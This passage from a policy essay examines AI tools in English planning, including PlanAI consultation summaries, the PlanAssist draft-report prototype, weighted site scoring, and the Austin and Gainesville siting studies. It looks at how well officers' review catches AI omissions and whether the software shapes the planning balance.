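The drawing checks were less accurate. The system scored 0.78 for north arrows and 0.71 for the red line around the site, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed features and false alarms both lower the score. These errors probably matter less than a missed signature, because an officer can see at a glance whether a plan has a north arrow.

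Malmqvist and Barber also want the system to learn from officers' corrections. People give extra review to cases where the model has low confidence, and the system is never allowed to approve its own output, however well it performs. This is sensible, but the extra review won't pick up a signature the model missed, because there is no low-confidence entry for it. All the results predate live use, so they can't show whether the corrections help.

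### Summarising what residents write

When a council consults on a draft plan, it has to understand and respond to what people send in. *The government wants local authorities to embrace AI*, by Lord, a planning professor at the University of Liverpool, describes submissions that range from a few sentences to more than 100 pages and can number in the tens of thousands. Lord and his colleagues developed PlanAI with Greater Cambridge Shared Planning, the planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire. PlanAI writes a short summary of each submission and an overview of the main points for and against, with citations to the submissions that raised them.

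PlanAI's developers, Green, Lord and colleagues, explain in *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* that they adapted an existing OpenAI model, whereas MHCLG has described the tool as a bespoke language model trained on 15 years of Cambridge's consultations. They say they refined their code by running it on about 100,000 past representations and comparing the results with what officers had published. A second AI compares each new summary with the original, and the tool revises the summary until the two agree.

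In January 2025 the team tested PlanAI on three live consultations. Local Government Lawyer's *New AI planning tool summarised thousands of public consultation pages in minutes* reports that they covered guidance on the Cambridge Biomedical Campus, planning obligations and health impact assessments. Officers working in the usual way took about 18 hours to write summaries of the 320 submissions, while PlanAI produced its summaries and an overview in 16 minutes.

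Green and colleagues put the officers' total at 65 hours, including processing and responding, so the 18 hours of summarising that the tool replaced were a little over a quarter of the work. Those 18 hours average about three and a half minutes for each of the 320 submissions, and presumably included some reading. The tool therefore saves less time if officers still read everything, as Lord promises they will in Cambridge City Council's *Harnessing the power of AI to transform planning consultations* (2025).

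Greater Cambridge Shared Planning compared the AI's summaries with the officers' and found no noticeable difference in quality. It attributed any differences to wording or to points that the AI had included and the officers had not. The developers call the comparison independent, although the planning service had helped to build the tool and two of its staff are co-authors. The comparison was also qualitative, so it did not measure how often the AI or the officers missed a point.

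Green and colleagues claim that their design makes it "not possible" for the tool to invent comments or miss key points. This is too strong, because a second language model can overlook the same sentence as the first. The planning service's own examples also give some reason for doubt. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* prints five pairs of officer and AI summaries. In one pair, the officer's summary is entirely about the draft guidance's thin treatment of hospital infrastructure. The AI summary details five other criticisms but omits that one. The document doesn't print the original submission, so it's unclear whether the tool missed the point or worked from a different part of the text. In another pair, the officer left things out, including a complaint that a new car park would add to congestion.

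MHCLG then paid for trials with five more authorities: Greenwich, Hull, Milton Keynes, Tameside and the Liverpool City Region. It gave £45,000 for this work, according to MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), and officers checked whether the AI summaries captured what people had written. MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of around 90%, along with several problems:

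- In Greenwich, the tool attached some comments to the wrong policies, and policies that overlapped made this worse.
- Some reports on themes didn't at first distinguish an issue that many people had raised from one that few had, so the teams had to adjust the model.
- Some authorities spent two to three weeks redacting responses, formatting data and rerunning the tool before they had usable results.

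The 90% figure therefore applies to one step in a longer process. A separate trial by three Devon councils had a similar outcome with different software. *Plymouth, South Hams and West Devon improve analysis with AI*, a 2025 government case study, reports a 66% improvement in processing time and calls officer oversight essential. The councils had not yet tested AI summaries on long technical responses, where a summary would save the most reading but could also omit the most detail.

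Some residents would rather not have AI summarise their views. When Greater Cambridge offered an opt-out in its latest Local Plan consultation, about 5% of respondents took it, and officers analysed those responses manually. *Public and Stakeholder Consultation on the use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning*, by Green, Lord and colleagues, reports that participants in earlier focus groups had little trust in AI tools and wanted people to check the work throughout.

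### The cost of finding an omission

Missing a point can matter more in planning than in an opinion poll. Haycock (2026), in *AI In Planning Casework*, notes that a single good argument can affect the decision, while a hundred poor ones are unlikely to carry much weight. A tool may therefore report the most common themes accurately but still leave out a letter that should change the plan.

Suppose a council proposes 200 homes on a field and receives 3,000 comments, mostly about traffic. One resident writes a page about traffic and adds that a blocked drain floods the lower half of the field every winter. The AI summarises this comment as an objection about traffic. The officer reads the summaries and reports that residents raised no flooding concerns, and councillors choose the site in good faith without anyone having considered the drain.

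How easily a reviewer could catch such an error depends on the output.

| AI output | Checking what is there | Finding what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary from an old map | Compare the line with the map | The same comparison shows it |
| List of protected trees | Compare each entry with the order | Tick off the order's own list |
| List of personal details to remove | Confirm each item | Read the whole document |
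| Summary of one letter | Compare it with the letter | Read the letter |
| Overview of thousands of letters | Follow the citations | Read all the letters |

Most of Extract's current tasks are in the rows where checking takes little work. That is a good reason to be more comfortable with it than with the other tools, even though its error rate looks worse. This could change as it takes on more text. In June 2026 MHCLG was planning a pilot with Section 106 agreements, which can legally commit a developer to provide things like affordable housing. An officer may have to read a whole agreement to be sure that Extract hasn't missed an obligation.

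Green and colleagues recommend that officers check a sample of consultation summaries and also go back to the full original when they review and respond to a submission. Sampling is a reasonable way to find out whether a tool is generally reliable, but a poor way to find rare omissions. If 30 of the 3,000 summaries leave out something important, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. With a sample of 300, that chance falls to about 4%, but the officer would still expect to find only three of the 30. The other 27 would stay in the file unless finding those three led the officer to check the rest.

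The people who wrote the letters can check the summaries more easily, because they already know what they meant. Greater Cambridge emails respondents their summaries and lets them ask for changes. In its latest consultation, it also used a version of the tool that shows people a summary as they submit a comment, so that they can amend it first. The resident with the flooded field would have a good chance of noticing that the drain was missing from the summary, if he or she read it.

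No single respondent can check the overview report in this way. Its citations let an officer trace each point to a letter, so an invented objection should be fairly easy to catch. The council could also list every submission that the overview never cites and read those in full. This would still miss an omission if, for example, the overview cites a letter on traffic but leaves out what it says about flooding. An officer can only find that omission by reading the original letter, which the Planning Inspectorate now requires authorities to supply alongside an AI summary in its casework.

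## AI that drafts the recommendation on an application

PlanAssist reads and summarises planning documents, drafts the officer's report and recommends a decision, which makes it an AI-augmented system. MHCLG began testing the prototype with three English councils in May 2026, under the name Augmented Planning Decisions. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research division, developed it with Google Cloud and Faculty, a British AI company. It runs on Google's Gemini models and handles householder applications first.

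The government had bidders build a working prototype in two weeks, and planners helped judge the results. Dezeen's *UK government hires Google to develop AI planning tool* (2026) reports that Google Cloud beat four other firms to a £6.9 million contract running from February 2026 to May 2028. The government's press release lists the contract's value as £8.2 million. Adding 20% VAT to the lower figure gives roughly the higher one, though neither source gives this explanation.

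### From application form to draft report

Suppose the family with the two-storey rear extension lives in one of the trial areas. OKDIARIO's *Un 58 % menos de tiempo*, a Spanish news report on the project, and the developers' posts describe roughly the same steps.

PlanAssist first checks that the family has supplied every document the council needs. Inside Housing quotes Geoff Keal as warning that AI "is only as good as the information it's working with". His company, TerraQuest, operates the Planning Portal, a website for submitting applications. Keal was talking about incomplete and inconsistent applications, but a complete application can also be wrong. The software can confirm that the floor plan is there even if it shows the neighbour's kitchen window a metre from its real position.

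The next check is for restrictions on the site, such as Tree Preservation Orders. It depends on digital records like those that councils make with Extract, so any gaps in those records will probably carry over into the draft report.

PlanAssist then compares the proposal with local and national policy. Maltby and Leow (2026), writing on behalf of Faculty in *How we're building AI to help fix the English planning system*, say that officers can click on each finding to see the information behind it. If the software finds that the extension passes the 45-degree daylight test, the officer should be able to trace that result to a drawing. The feature helps less with a policy that extensions must suit the character of the street, because the citation leads to the policy's wording and the officer still has to decide whether the design meets it.

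The software also summarises comments from neighbours and official consultees. Maltby and Leow say that people now use AI to write complaints, and that councils receive more complaints than ever. Haycock describes AI-assisted submissions in planning casework that are extremely long and contain factual errors. One AI system will therefore sometimes summarise what another wrote. If a neighbour's chatbot cites a withdrawn policy, an accurate summary will repeat the mistake, and the officer will catch it only if they know the policy or look it up.

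All this goes into a draft report. In *Unlocking UK house-building with AI-accelerated planning*, a post for Google DeepMind, Larter and Thacker (2026) describe a first draft with citations, a rationale and proposed conditions. According to Maltby and Leow, the software recommends that the council accept the application, accept it with conditions or decline it. For this family, it might recommend approval on condition that a side window has obscured glass.

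The officer reviews the draft, edits or overrules any part of it, and decides. PlanAssist records its work at every step, which should help an auditor trace a wrong daylight result back to a misread drawing. The record is less reliable as an explanation of why the software recommended approval, because a language model's written reasoning may not be what determined its answer.

That leaves the officer with the site visit, any further enquiries, the final weighing of benefits and harms, and the decision. As Lester Aldridge's *National Scheme Of Delegation* (2026) explains, officers must now decide almost all householder applications, so neighbours can't get a doubtful draft sent to a committee by objecting.

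### Administrative work or planning balance

MHCLG says the software is limited to administrative work and leaves the balancing to the officer. But according to Dezeen, the contract award notice includes identifying material considerations, "evaluating planning balance" and "decision reasoning" among the processes for AI to automate.

These descriptions are hard to reconcile once the software makes a recommendation. Suppose the extension meets every policy except that it would take some afternoon light from the kitchen next door. Whether the draft recommends approval or refusal, it implies a judgement about whether the larger home is worth the lost light. The software has therefore done a first version of the planning balance, even if the officer does the final one.

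The software could avoid this by leaving the recommendation blank whenever policies conflict. Maltby and Leow say officers will use their judgement to manage trade-offs and overlaps between policies. This could mean the software leaves those questions open, or that it answers them and the officer corrects the answer. The difference matters a good deal for oversight, but neither Faculty's account nor DeepMind's June post explains which is meant.

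The notice describes what the government set out to buy, but the working prototype may do less. MHCLG said in June that it expected the design to change significantly during testing. A web page by the UK government's AI team describes the product as support with "policy checks, evidence handling and report drafting", which is probably the most accurate official summary. If the tool does draft the planning balance, it conflicts with the advice in *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* that planners should not delegate value judgements to AI at all.

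The contract notice also gives a long-term aim of "near-instant decisions for straightforward applications". In public, MHCLG describes the aim as near-instant "processing", which could end with a draft waiting for an officer, whereas a decision is the answer the applicant receives. Neighbours normally have 21 days to comment, so faster software alone would not make decisions near-instant. The government would have to shorten or drop consultation for these cases, or count the time only from when consultation ends.

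### What the trials reported

Barnet, Camden and Dorset volunteered for the first trials, and MHCLG chose them because they have different planning environments and computer systems. *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026) reported in October that PlanAssist had reduced assessment times for householder applications by up to 58%. OKDIARIO noticed that the post gives 58% as a maximum in one paragraph and as an average in another. If three councils saved 58%, 40% and 25%, for example, "up to 58%" would be true, but the average saving would be 41%.

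Google DeepMind also said that officers had approved more than 70% of the reports unchanged, which does not establish that those reports were right. The officers' edits to the rest could be anything from a corrected street name to a reversed recommendation.

After the October announcements, OKDIARIO found that neither the government nor Google DeepMind had published the number of cases, the method of measuring the time saved or the number of errors. There was no published independent evaluation either, so all the figures came from organisations with a stake in the project.

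The percentages are more reliable when they are based on more cases. If officers had left 14 of 20 reports unchanged, the rate over many more cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. If they had left 1,400 of 2,000 unchanged, it would almost certainly be within a few points of 70%.

The timing method could matter even more. A fair comparison would use similar applications with and without PlanAssist, and count the time officers spend opening citations and correcting the draft. It would also directly measure how long reports took without the tool. If officers instead estimated this from memory, they could easily be wrong by an hour, which would make the 58% figure wrong too.

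To measure an error rate, somebody would have to establish the right answers independently, for instance by having experienced officers assess the same applications without seeing the drafts. That is slow and expensive, and even experienced officers will disagree on some cases. But several kinds of error are unambiguous, such as a missed conservation area, a wrong measurement or a citation to the wrong policy, and the developers could count those separately.

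The government has nevertheless gone ahead with a larger trial. In June MHCLG planned to add nine councils if the prototype showed clear benefits, while *AI tool to slash planning decision times* mentioned up to ten. The government has now chosen twelve: Ashford, Bristol, Cumberland, Lambeth, Newcastle, North Lincolnshire, Nottingham, Redbridge, Rochdale, South Gloucestershire, Stoke-on-Trent and Westminster. They will join in three groups during a 12-month phase with live applications. If the trial goes well, the government wants to offer PlanAssist to every English council before the end of 2027, although councils won't have to use it.

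A longer trial in more varied places is a reasonable way to learn more, provided someone measures errors as well as time. The trial may also get some outside scrutiny, since five of the fifteen councils are London boroughs. *AI planning tools rolled out across London boroughs* (2026), a London Assembly press release updated in late November, announced that the Assembly's planning committee would continue investigating the use of AI in planning.

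### The case for speed

The government argues that simple applications take up too much of officers' time and leave families waiting too long. It also expects decisions to become more consistent and officers to have more time for major housing schemes, which would support its target of 1.5 million new homes.

The 58% saving applies to an officer's assessment work, so the family's wait will fall by much less unless other things change. If an officer spends five hours assessing the extension, the saving is just under three hours, but most of the eight weeks is consultation and time in a queue. The government's four-week target leaves only seven days outside the normal consultation period, although officers can do some of the work while they wait for comments.

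Saving officers' time can shorten the queue of applications. An officer who needs 42% of the previous time for each assessment could do about 2.4 times as many, if nothing else delayed the work. But MHCLG also promises more time for complex applications and for discussing proposals with residents. Councils can't use those same hours to clear simpler applications, such as loft conversions, so each council will have to choose how to divide the time it saves.

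Staff shortages strengthen the case for some kind of help. *Resource shortages blamed for planning delays* (Eichler, 2026) reports that 69% of respondents to AtkinsRéalis research named planning authorities' resources as the main cause of delay. AtkinsRéalis, one of the firms that lost the PlanAssist contract, may well want to sell councils other help. The finding would also support hiring more planners, and the government says it has hired 420.

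Professional bodies have mostly welcomed the project, at least in the statements the government published. Chris Williamson, president of the Royal Institute of British Architects, supported the experiment but wanted architects and planners to maintain "critical human oversight" of design quality. His members have a strong interest in faster planning decisions. He cited the institute's research, in which 80% of practices reported significant delays from planning backlogs and over 10% had abandoned projects.

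The Planning Officers Society welcomed the June announcement but singled out Extract for praise. The Association of Directors of Environment, Economy, Planning and Transport, which represents senior council officials, spoke more generally of efficiency and transparency. The Planning Inspectorate was more guarded. It emphasised that its guidance supports human control, and said it would review that guidance as the technology improves.

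Quotations in a government announcement are weak evidence of what planners think, because officials are unlikely to print hostile ones. MHCLG acknowledges that planners and the public have concerns about AI in public services. It also says that planners who had started testing the prototype saw it as a way to improve job satisfaction as well as efficiency, but doesn't say how many of them it asked.

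### From author to reviewer

An officer who writes a report has to settle each point before writing it down. For example, the officer can't honestly write about daylight without finding out where the window is. When an AI has already drafted the report, the officer has to decide whether to check each point.

| Part of the report | An officer who writes it | An officer who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
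| Daylight | Measures the window and works out the result | Decides whether the measurement needs checking |
| Objections | Reads the letters and picks out the important points | Reads the summary and decides which letters to open |
| Planning balance | Forms a view in order to explain it | Decides whether the view on the page is acceptable |
| Conditions | Thinks about what could go wrong | Decides whether the proposed conditions are enough |

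The change affects the planning balance most. In a discretionary system, many borderline cases have two defensible outcomes. One careful officer might approve the family's extension because the kitchen next door would still be fairly bright, while another might refuse it because the room is already gloomy. A reviewer who checks only whether the draft is reasonable will accept either outcome, so whichever one the software suggested will stand. The software's suggestions could then determine the outcome of most close cases, even if they contain no factual errors and the officer reads every draft.

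To avoid this, the reviewer has to ask what the right decision is before considering whether the draft's answer is acceptable, which is harder when the reviewer sees that answer first. An image published with GadgetBond's *UK rolls out Google DeepMind's PlanAssist AI for housing decisions* (2026) shows an application form under a green stamp that reads "PlanAssist Recommended Approval - for planner review". The working software may display its recommendation less prominently, but an officer who sees such a stamp first will read the rest of the file already knowing the recommendation.

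Planning bodies already judge reports that others have written. In *Cape Town Planning Tribunal agreed with officials almost every time*, Bloom (2026) examined 1,328 rulings by a tribunal that is supposed to be an independent check on the city's planners.

The tribunal's decisions matched the city's recommendation in 1,192 cases, and the minutes recorded no explicit departure from it in the others. AI had no reported part in this. High agreement can also mean the planners' reports were good, and Bloom notes that the tribunal may have disagreed in ways the minutes don't show.

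One of the cases is harder to attribute to good reports, and it shows that reviewers can approve an application even after hearing about a gap in the evidence. The tribunal approved a rezoning for two large data centres by four votes to one, although objectors said the developer's submission had left out the demand for electricity and water, which they had worked out themselves. The tribunal deferred the issue to a later site plan, and the member who voted against said most of the panel didn't know what the scheme would need.

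A planning officer using PlanAssist is in a stronger position than that tribunal in some respects, because the officer can rewrite the draft, visit the site and telephone the applicant. However, the software can weaken the senior officer's check, because the case officer and the senior officer may both be reviewing a draft without either having worked through the evidence from the beginning.

The prospect of an appeal may give officers another reason to check an AI-drafted recommendation to refuse, though approvals rarely go to appeal. Haycock says the Planning Inspectorate's September 2026 guidance requires parties who use AI in their evidence to identify where they used it, describe their checks and take responsibility for accuracy. A council that relied on an AI-drafted report to defend a refusal would presumably have to do this, and an officer who had checked very little would find it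 awkward to describe those checks.

### Site visits, local knowledge and training

MHCLG says that planners want to spend their time visiting sites and talking to people, and that the software will free them to do so. That will depend on how councils use the hours saved. A manager with a long queue could instead decide that the drawings and photographs in the file are enough to assess a simple extension without a visit. The published trial figures don't cover site visits, so they don't show which is happening.

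An officer who visits the site before reading the draft is better placed to challenge it. The three-week consultation period makes this practical, because the software can't finish its summary of objections until the comments are in. The officer could visit during that period, write a few lines on the main issues, and then compare them with the draft.

MHCLG says that local knowledge will also remain with the officer. Officers gain some of this knowledge from the searches that the software now does. An officer who looks through old files for similar extensions on a street might learn by accident that several of its cellars flood. Experienced officers already know such things and can use them to challenge a draft. Their successors may know less and so be weaker reviewers, although more time with residents could make up some of the loss. A trial of a few months is too short to show whether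 this happens.

The same problem affects junior staff more directly. New planning officers often start with householder applications, which are small enough to learn on. Writing the reports teaches them to read drawings, find the relevant policies and explain why a neighbour's objection did or didn't change the result. MHCLG lists hunting for information and cross-referencing policies among the tasks that no planner enjoys, and expects officers to develop professionally once they have less of this work. That is plausible for someone who can already write a sound report, but a trainee who has only ever corrected drafts may struggle to recognise a bad one.

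A council could protect some of this training by having trainees write one report in five before they see the software's version. If those reports took as long as they did without the software, a 58% saving in the trainees' assessment time would fall to about 46%. A senior officer could then compare each pair of reports and settle the differences by going back to the file or the site. The trainee would learn from the comparison, and the council would build its own record of the software's mistakes.

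## AI that proposes plans and sites

An officer reviewing a PlanAssist draft has a finished proposal to judge, but in plan-making the proposal doesn't exist yet. A council that needs a site for 200 homes can use software to score every field in the district, or to draw layouts for a new neighbourhood. There may be thousands of possible answers, too many for anyone to review, so planners exercise most of their control before and after the software runs. They first define what counts as a good plan, then select a result, amend it or reject them all.

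### Setting the weights

A simple scoring formula for housing sites looks like this:

score = w1 × access + w2 × cost + w3 × equity

Access might measure how easily residents could reach jobs and shops, and equity might measure how much the homes would help a neglected part of town. Each criterion has a score from 0 to 10, where 10 is best, so a cheap site scores highly on cost. The weights w1, w2 and w3 set how much each criterion counts.

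Suppose a council is choosing between a field beside the station and a disused brickworks in a poorer district. Its officers first try weights of 5, 3 and 2, and then raise the equity weight to 4.

| Site | Access | Cost | Equity | Score with weights 5, 3, 2 | Score with weights 5, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Station field | 8 | 6 | 3 | 64 | 70 |
| Brickworks | 5 | 5 | 8 | 56 | 72 |

With the same sites, the field ranks first when w3 is 2 and the brickworks ranks first when it is 4, because the order changes once w3 passes 3.6. Whoever sets the weights is therefore making the planning decision about where the homes go. An officer who checks only the final ranking will find the arithmetic correct with either weight.

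Weights are easier to debate when they are stated as exchange rates. If access has a weight of 5 and equity a weight of 2, one extra point for access makes up for losing two and a half points for equity. A councillor may have no opinion on whether the equity weight should be 2, but can probably say whether that trade is fair.

Someone also has to choose a scale for converting pounds into points, and that choice can affect the ranking. Suppose the software gives 10 to the cheapest site and 0 to the most expensive. If the only two candidates cost £20 million and £22 million, they are ten points apart. Adding a third site at £40 million shrinks that gap to one point, which affects the ranking of the first two as much as cutting the cost weight by 90%. A landowner could cause this by proposing a site with no chance of being chosen.

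Planners can also set constraints, which no score can outweigh. If the council requires an equity score of at least 5, the station field is excluded however cheap it is. Constraints suit requirements that the council wouldn't give up for any other benefit, such as keeping new homes off land that floods.

It helps to agree the weights before anyone sees the ranking, because otherwise officers can adjust them until a favoured site wins, and the published calculation will look just as sound. Officers should also report how far each weight can move before the winner changes. In the example, the equity weight has to rise by 80%, which is fairly reassuring, but if a rise from 2 to 2.1 were enough, the ranking would be a poor guide.

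A council could also publish its weights when it consults on the draft plan, so that residents can comment on them and the inspector can test them.

### Charging stations in Austin

Choi's search for car-charging sites covered three counties around Austin. The data included population, traffic, existing chargers, electricity substations, land cover, race, income, housing and car ownership. Choi followed a method from Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, dividing 1,206 small census areas into three groups (382 near the I-35 highway, 131 rural and 693 others) and scoring each group with a different list of variables.

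Choosing which variables to include is also a value judgement. The model for the 693 areas included race and income, and the highway model included whether the federal government had designated an area as disadvantaged. The rural model included none of these, so a poor rural area got no extra priority for being poor. Choi lists the variables but not their weights, so a resident couldn't work out how much traffic would outweigh poverty.

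Land near the highway ranked as the most suitable, partly because the highway model's instructions gave priority to places close to I-35. Choi cites earlier research which found that census tracts near such corridors already tend to have 2.7 times more public chargers and 5.3 times more fast chargers. The map of disadvantaged areas came from Justice40, a federal initiative that the Trump administration has since dropped, and a model will keep applying an old policy until someone removes it.

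Choi used three kinds of AI, and each needed checking in a different way.

| Kind of AI | What it did | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Geospatial AI | Classified land cover from a satellite image and found car parks in 70 aerial images | Some "car parks" fell on private residential land or in natural areas |
| Generative AI | Predicted a suitability map directly from a satellite image | It was less accurate on new images, and it struggled to identify the least suitable land |
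| Language model | Ran a demonstration chatbot that guided planners through a site review | Language models can state false things confidently |

Choi removed the doubtful car parks by comparing them with the city's 2023 land-use map. The car-park search covered only the city because zoning data were scarce elsewhere. Adding the car parks changed the overall map only slightly but produced several new sites. Choi also used Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to draw chargers onto pictures of two sites. Sora added solar panels and extra parking, although it had no information about the type of area.

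Choi trained and tested the generative model on 103 pairs of images, each made up of a satellite image and the matching suitability map from the earlier analysis. The model scored 0.87 on the training images and 0.82 on the fifth held back for testing, on a measure of image similarity that runs from 0 to 1. A second measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, fell from 22.8 to 17.5, which implies that the typical squared error was more than three times as large on the new images. Neither measure shows whether the model found the best sites, because a predicted map could match the original across large areas of empty countryside and still miss the only good site.

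Even if the generative model copied the original analysis perfectly, planners would have less control. They can change the variables in the original analysis, whereas the generative model takes in a photograph and produces a map. Its priorities come from the maps it was trained on, so planners have no variable such as w3 to adjust. Choi suggests that releasing such models could help rural regions and tribal nations that have few research staff. The models would save them work, but would also apply priorities from Austin, where the analysis found no highly suitable rural site.

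Choi wants planners to keep the leading role with all three kinds of AI. They should compare geospatial results with land-use data before using them, verify AI outputs in the field, and test whether a generative model works equally well for different communities. Residents should know when an estimate comes from AI and have simple tools for auditing it. Choi doesn't set an accuracy level above which planners could relax these checks, and treats the right threshold for trust as an open problem.

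Those checks would catch a garden mislabelled as a car park. They would be less likely to reveal that residents disagree with favouring the highway, because the map could still be accurate. An auditing tool would need to show the criteria and weights as well as the results.

### Scooters in Gainesville

The Gainesville scooter study began with a city rule that had stopped serving its purpose. The rule requires scooter companies to place at least 10% of their fleets in designated "equity zones", and the companies largely complied. But the University of Florida reports that the zones accounted for about 3% of monthly trips, compared with about 84% around the university campus, and that scooters in the zones often stood unused for 75 to 100 hours or more. If the companies placed exactly 10% of their scooters in the zones, each scooter there made, on average, just over a quarter as many trips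 as one elsewhere.

*Symbiotic Planning Theory* calls this a "compliance trap". The city wanted people in the zones to have transport, but it measured parked scooters.

The researchers used deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many arrangements, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually learns to produce high-scoring ones. The first version was rewarded only for usage, so it concentrated scooters near the campus. The team also collected 235 survey responses and held interviews and workshops, which the paper describes as the programme's first systematic community engagement in four years. People in the zones had trouble walking to the scooters, and some had no bank account to pay with. The rides also cost money, while a small local transit service was free.

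Planners and residents then revised the limits on the model, and the team retrained it. The new plan placed 187 scooters at 113 locations, compared with 189 at 103 in the earlier plan. The university says the new plan covers the equity zones better and has better connections with public transport, but its account includes no figures for either improvement.

The plan also can't solve every problem that residents raised. Moving scooters can shorten the walk and might avoid some competition with the free service, but it can't give anyone a bank account or make a ride cheaper. For those problems the city would need something like a cash payment option or a discount, which no choice of weights in a siting model would produce. The survey was therefore useful partly because it found problems that the siting model couldn't address.

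The paper recommends breaking results down by community, publishing dashboards, keeping audit trails and giving residents a way to file complaints. Because the group's cycle makes continued use of the model depend on outcomes, the city should notice if the ten extra locations attract no riders. But the figures of 113 and 187 describe where a model would put scooters, and only a real deployment could show whether people in the zones would use them.

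### Software that draws the layout

Zheng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to whole neighbourhoods in *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (2023). *Research on the Spatial Data Intelligent Foundation Model* (2024) explains how this type of planner works. The software represents the area as a network of connected pieces of land and road. It places land uses one at a time, say a school and then a park, and later adds road segments. It is scored only at the end of each phase, on how efficiently the land or roads are arranged, and it learns to make choices that raise the score. If the score leaves out noise, the software is not trained to keep the school away from a noisy main road.

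A single score suits a planner with one clear aim, but people in a neighbourhood have different aims. *AI Agent as Urban Planner* (2023) used several learning agents and a consensus method to account for stakeholders with competing aims.

Generative systems learn from existing places instead of from a reward. In *Towards Automated Urban Planning*, Wang, Lu and Fu (2022) treat a neighbourhood plan as a kind of picture. They divide an empty one-kilometre square into a grid, and the model sets the number of shops, schools and other places in each cell based on the surrounding area. The planner can give instructions, such as the level of greenery. *Automated Urban Planning aware Spatial Hierarchies and Human Instructions* (2022) describes a model that lays out broad zones first and detailed land uses second. It warns that a generator without rules can produce unusable layouts. *Intelli-Planner*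 (2026) combines a language model with reinforcement learning to customise plans.

Instructions make these systems easier to direct but can be vaguer than a weight. If a planner asks for more greenery without saying what to give up, the model has to choose what to reduce, perhaps homes or shops. The training data also influence the model's priorities. If poorer districts in the data have fewer parks, the model may learn to put fewer parks in poorer districts. Wang and his co-authors want models to learn from both the good and the bad in existing communities, which requires somebody to decide which communities are good.

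These systems are still some way from writing a plan that a council could adopt unchanged. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design* and concluded that generative AI can't yet produce comprehensive plans or layouts that comply with regulations on its own. They also found that it doesn't reliably improve a proposal through repeated revision.

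Clear cases of an authority adopting a machine-made plan are hard to identify. Neither the Austin study nor the published accounts of the Gainesville study report that officials adopted the AI's output. The Chinese company Baidu agreed with Hebei Province to help make Xiongan New Area a "smart city", but that is a technology partnership, not a machine-made plan. A German tool is closer to everyday use. *From Causal Discovery to Implementation* (Jin, Handrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly funded system for siting scooter hubs in 29 cities, with a public dashboard from June 2026 and the source code due in December. Open code would let residents look for the weights, but a public dashboard doesn't show that a city has followed the system's recommendations.

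Adoption may also be hard to recognise. If officers use a software score to cut 80 sites to five, and councillors then debate and adopt two of them, the minutes will record a human decision even though the software had already eliminated 75 of the sites.

### Whether these tools widen the choice

Hao, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Empowering Scenario Planning with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that planners consider too few possibilities. A detailed plan takes so much effort that a team usually prepares only one or a handful. Teams also tend to consider only one or two uncertainties about the future, and their professional background can leave blind spots. Software could produce many more candidate plans, including some that no expert would have thought of. Hao and colleagues compare such plans to a move that astonished experts when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Lee Sedol.

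The comparison with Go is limited, because Go players agree on what counts as winning and people in a planning dispute often don't. A surprising plan might be brilliant, or it might score well because of a gap in the formula, for instance if homes get a high access score for being beside a bus stop that has one bus a day.

A large number of plans doesn't guarantee much variety either. A thousand layouts made with the same weights may look different on the map but share the same priorities. A council would learn more from running the model with several sets of weights, although even this can hide a good option. Suppose the earlier example had a third site, an old bus depot that scores 6 for access, 5 for cost and 6 for equity. Neither rival beats it on everything, and some councillors would surely see it as the natural compromise. Yet no set of positive weights puts it first. The depot beats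 the brickworks only if w1 is more than twice w3, and it beats the station field only if three times w3 exceeds twice w1 plus w2. These conditions can't both hold, because if w1 is more than twice w3, then twice w1 is already more than four times w3.

A planner who is shown only the winning sites will not see the depot. If the council instead required a score of at least 6 for both access and equity, the depot would be the only site left. Officers should therefore look at the separate scores, as well as the totals, for every site that meets the constraints.

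The main objection to these tools is that they hide value judgements in their parameters. This is fair, but officers' judgements also contain hidden weights. When an officer writes that a site's benefits outweigh its harms, nobody can calculate how much equity counted. A published formula is easier to challenge because an objector can change one number and see whether the result changes. The objection is much stronger against a model like Choi's image generator, where objectors have no number to change.

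Who sets the weights also matters. Choi expects planners with computing skills to gain influence over colleagues who lack them. The analyst who sets the weight for equity at 2 could have more effect on where 200 homes go than any councillor who votes on the plan. Elected members could take back some of that power by approving the weights themselves, ideally as exchange rates they can defend to residents.

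Hao and colleagues likewise think people should set the criteria and constraints, while software handles the heavy computation. For models with no visible weights, they suggest tools that estimate which variables influenced a result. They warn that confirmation bias may lead experts to accept explanations that match what they already believe. For example, a planner who has always favoured the station field may not closely examine an explanation that cites its excellent access.

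Their other concern is that models learn from past data, while a plan has to work in a future that may be quite different. Rerunning the scores under several possible futures partly addresses this. If the station field scores highest only if trains keep running every ten minutes, councillors need to know that before they vote.

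## Automatic approval under fixed rules

At the AI-automated level, software approves an ordinary case without anyone looking at it first. By contrast, an officer reads PlanAssist's draft before it takes effect, and councillors see a list of sites before they adopt a plan.

A service of this kind needs five parts. For a council that issues permits for garden sheds, they might be:

- an eligibility gate, which admits only the cases that the rules cover, such as sheds under 2.5 metres high outside conservation areas
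- encoded rules, such as a minimum distance from the boundary
- an automatic result, here a permit that arrives as soon as the applicant pays the fee
- a route to an officer for every shed that fails the gate or a rule
- checks afterwards, such as a visit to the finished shed

Many American cities and counties already use a platform called SolarAPP+ to approve home solar panels automatically. They issue a construction permit, which confirms that the design meets the building, electrical and fire codes. This involves no discretionary planning decision, such as weighing the panels against the character of the street. The results are therefore useful evidence about automating fixed rules, but not about automating the planning balance.

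### How SolarAPP+ issues a permit

The National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), a US government laboratory, launched the SolarAPP+ software in July 2021. *Final Technical Report* (Dalecki, Cook and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 65,000 permits by the end of 2024, when the non-profit SolarAPP Foundation took over the software.

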